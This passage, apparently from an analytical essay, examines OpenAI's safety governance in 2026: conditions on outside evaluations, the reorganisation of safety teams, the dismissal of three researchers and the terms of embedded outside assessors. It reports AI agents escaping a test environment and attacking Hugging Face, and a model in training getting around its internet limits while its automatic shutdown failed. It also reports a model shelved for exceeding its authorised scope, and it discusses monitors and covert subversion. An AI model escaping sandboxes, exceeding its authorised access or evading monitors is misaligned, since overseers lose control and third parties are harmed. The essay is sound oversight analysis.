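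The developer can also set conditions on an outside evaluation. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. METR disclosed this at the top of the page. The staff may have changed nothing, but readers can't know what METR would have written without the approval requirement.

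METR evidently reads the material, but its readers have to trust that the developer let it report what it found. QinetiQ's weakness as adviser on the Nimrod was different, because it signed reports it hadn't read. Barrett's team could publish whatever it liked about Google DeepMind but saw very little. Nobody has yet reviewed a frontier developer's safety case with both full access and full freedom to publish.

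### Moving safety staff into research

In July 2026, OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in a way that resembles what supporters of integrated teams argue for. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. The safety teams were to report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* takes these details from Wired, which had seen Heidecke's memo. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

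Chen's reason resembles the one that led manufacturers to put production engineers on their design teams. If a safety specialist sees a model only when it is nearly finished, she can find problems but do little about the choices that caused them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* accepts this argument but raises the concern that an integrated safety team may not act as a counterweight to people whose job is to make models more capable, as a separate team can. The article is an opinion piece and gives no example of an objection that the new structure suppressed.

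OpenAI's guidelines for training runs let the head of safety veto a run, but she reports to Glaese, an executive who is also in charge of research. If Glaese is also responsible for the run, the head of safety has to decide whether to stop her own manager's project. She might do it, but her review wouldn't be independent. Integrating safety with research may well improve what safety staff know, but also make it harder for them to refuse approval.

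The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team is partly about words. Constantin, relaying the Financial Times report, wrote that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI replied that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin admitted she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

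Both sides agree that senior staff now cover separate subjects. OpenAI says Jain is responsible for the whole picture, so outsiders at least know the name of one responsible person. But a model that is good at both hacking and improving itself falls under two of her leaders, and putting one person in charge doesn't ensure that anyone studies the combination. Nobody has published a comparison of OpenAI's safety decisions before and after the reorganisation, so for now the debate rests on Chen's argument in favour of it and an analogy with older industries against it.

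### How OpenAI learned of its own breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then took steps to contain them.

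The victim announced the attack four days before the developer identified the attacker. The monitoring team's claim in the three-team run would have failed here by at least a week. OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August looks like a response to this kind of delay, but its deadline starts with an alert, so it doesn't help if the monitors never raise one.

To assign responsibility for the breach, an investigator would need to know who ran the test environment, who was supposed to watch it, and what each of them had heard by 13 July. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI most needed someone in charge, a better reporting channel, or someone with a veto.

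OpenAI asked outsiders to investigate the breach. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation. They say the incident was unprecedented and OpenAI was still developing its internal policies as the work went on. This is one side's account, and all three had a strong interest in giving it because OpenAI had just dismissed them. If it is accurate, OpenAI asked an employee to share sensitive material with outside investigators before deciding what he could share.

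In September, a second incident tested automatic shutdown, the remedy that depends least on people. A model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, according to a former employee's account summarised by the Israeli newspaper Globes in *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. About a week later, OpenAI published its guidelines, in which it promises an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges an alert.

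An automatic pause still depends on people to build the switch, connect it to the right alarm and test it on a running model. The people who write the monitoring software and the people who run the computers may each assume the other group has done this. The switch therefore needs an owner as much as the safety case does, and a developer could easily ask the owner when it was last tested.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

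OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the scope people had authorised. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* calls the model cancelled, which sounds more final.

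Of the decisions made public so far, this one is the best evidence that internal safety tests can stop a flagship product. If everyone left objections to someone else, as a pure many-hands theory holds, we would not expect anyone to have refused to go ahead at such considerable expense.

It is much harder to find out who decided against the release. The News International attributes the decision to "the company". Under OpenAI's written framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides, but we don't know whether that happened here. Perhaps the group advised against the release and Sam Altman agreed, or perhaps Altman cancelled it before the group had met. The result for the public would be the same, but only the first would show that the review process works. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing the recommendation and the name of the person who acted on it.

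The timing also makes the decision less informative. The News International reports that the company had recently stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. Few executives would have wanted to approve a model that tended to exceed its instructions so soon afterwards. A release stopped when there had been no recent incidents and a competitor was about to launch would be stronger evidence that safety reviewers can block a model executives want to release.

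We also cannot know how many releases or runs OpenAI approved over someone's objection, and a company has a strong incentive to publicise the times it was careful. A yearly count of all recorded objections, with the outcome of each, would correct for this bias.

### Three dismissals

One of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the beginning of October 2026, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's work on safety cases. The company said that the three had mishandled sensitive information, but they give a different account in their letter:

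| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | What the letter says happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Monitoring models through their written reasoning; METR's contact on the Hugging Face inquiry | He tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led the safety-case programme | She opened a sensitive e-mail by accident, because IT hadn't removed her access to an executive's inbox, and reported it within minutes |
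| Mikita Balesni | Testing models' alignment; helped with the Hugging Face inquiry | He removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders, and kept his managers informed |

The researchers also deny leaking a story about new model designs to the press. They complain that they never had a chance to answer a rumour about a memo to the board. They don't dispute that Korbak and Balesni worked closely with outsiders, or that Wang opened the e-mail. The disagreement is over whether they broke a rule, and OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would let an outsider decide. It may have good reasons, since companies rarely publish details of a dismissal.

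Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals matter for safety cases, because a developer that invites outside reviewers needs employees who will talk to them frankly and who know what they may reveal. If the rule was clear and the three employees broke it, OpenAI should be able to publish it. If it was unclear, their former colleagues will reasonably conclude that it is safest to tell reviewers nothing. The three say in their letter that colleagues are already afraid, but having left the company, they aren't well placed to judge how common that fear is.

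The dismissals invite an uncomfortable comparison with Allan McDonald, who lost his position after telling the *Challenger* investigators what he knew. The comparison holds only if OpenAI dismissed the researchers for what they told outsiders about safety, which the company denies. But employees deciding whether to sign a written dissent must choose before they know why the researchers were dismissed. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the dismissals raised the expected penalty for speaking up, whatever OpenAI intended.

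The letter went to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The committee is the closest thing OpenAI has to a forum that can question its management. Korbak and colleagues ask it to hold the company to its promise of embedded outside auditors and to set out how staff may work with them. They also want OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, so that people can still follow what a model is doing from its written reasoning. They report that this is getting harder, and quote the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling the trend negative. Since both sides agree on the trend, the monitoring claim in any future safety case will probably rest on weaker evidence than it did in the last one.

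Wang's departure also removes someone who could explain why the first safety cases look as they do. OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, a leader of its safety-case programme and the main author of its safety reports within about three months.

### "The time for trial and error is over"

David Robinson's resignation essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He knew the rules well from this work and doubted that improving them would be enough.

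Robinson criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards when it finds some. He argues that this method more or less guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures get worse as models become more capable. If a loss of control could be irreversible, the company may have no chance to strengthen the safeguards afterwards. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him tracing the method to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

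Robinson wants AI companies to learn from safety experts in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where no single broken part or human mistake should be enough to cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his statement that OpenAI and other laboratories work with "far less redundancy and rigor". Sagan's warning about redundancy applies only partly here, since a second lock on the sandbox doesn't become less reliable because there is a first. Robinson also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking, and he wants it before developers build much more capable systems.

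OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The shelved Astra model supports the first claim. Robinson could reply that a company with enough safeguards wouldn't have got so far with a model it couldn't release.

The essay is limited evidence about teams. OpenAI had already disclosed the incidents that news reports repeat from the essay, and Robinson offers them as signs of a culture. He doesn't seem to describe a meeting where someone raised an objection and was overruled. He also points out that Anthropic has admitted accidentally switching off some of its own protections through wrong settings, so his complaint isn't specific to one company or organisational structure.

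He supervised the reports that explained each launch to the public, but under the framework he helped write, leadership made the decisions and he had no power to stop a launch. According to Tom's Hardware, he thought he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. Someone in that position has his name on the explanation, but his main way to protest is to resign, which he can do only once.

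### Assessors inside the company

A year before the embedded assessors arrived, OpenAI mostly asked outsiders to check particular claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to the company's claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 are the first test of this promise.

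| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
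| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors have more access than outsiders had before. They can see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and Transluce also gets documents from the safety cases. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

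The restrictions on conversation matter most for finding neglected interfaces. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, counted only two assessors who seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging system that employees use. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An outsider under the same restrictions would have missed the doubts that the Mars Climate Orbiter navigators raised by e-mail.

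OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He has a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support his claim that Altman overpromised, since few employees lack access to the company's messaging system or need approval to talk to a colleague.

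Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so OpenAI can't hide that it is withholding something. Several refusals on the same subject would help readers see where to look further.

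Dividing the work among four assessors also recreates the difficulty of the three-team run. Apollo comes closest to a joint claim, because it asks both whether a model would try to subvert its developer and whether somebody would catch it. But none of the tasks thezvi lists tests whether a sandbox would hold, although agents had escaped from a test environment four months earlier. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and used the Hugging Face breach as its example. Even if all four assessors report good news, someone still has to judge whether their findings together show that the run is safe, and the published terms don't give that job to any assessor.

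Thezvi's main objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. To do so, an assessor could pick a recent training run and ask to see the dissent, the reply and each leader's approval. This check would require fewer technical skills than the present assessments and take much less than four months. It would also show whether the announced vetoes exist in practice.

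OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results inform decisions to release a model. Barrett's team couldn't find similar information about Gemini 2.5.
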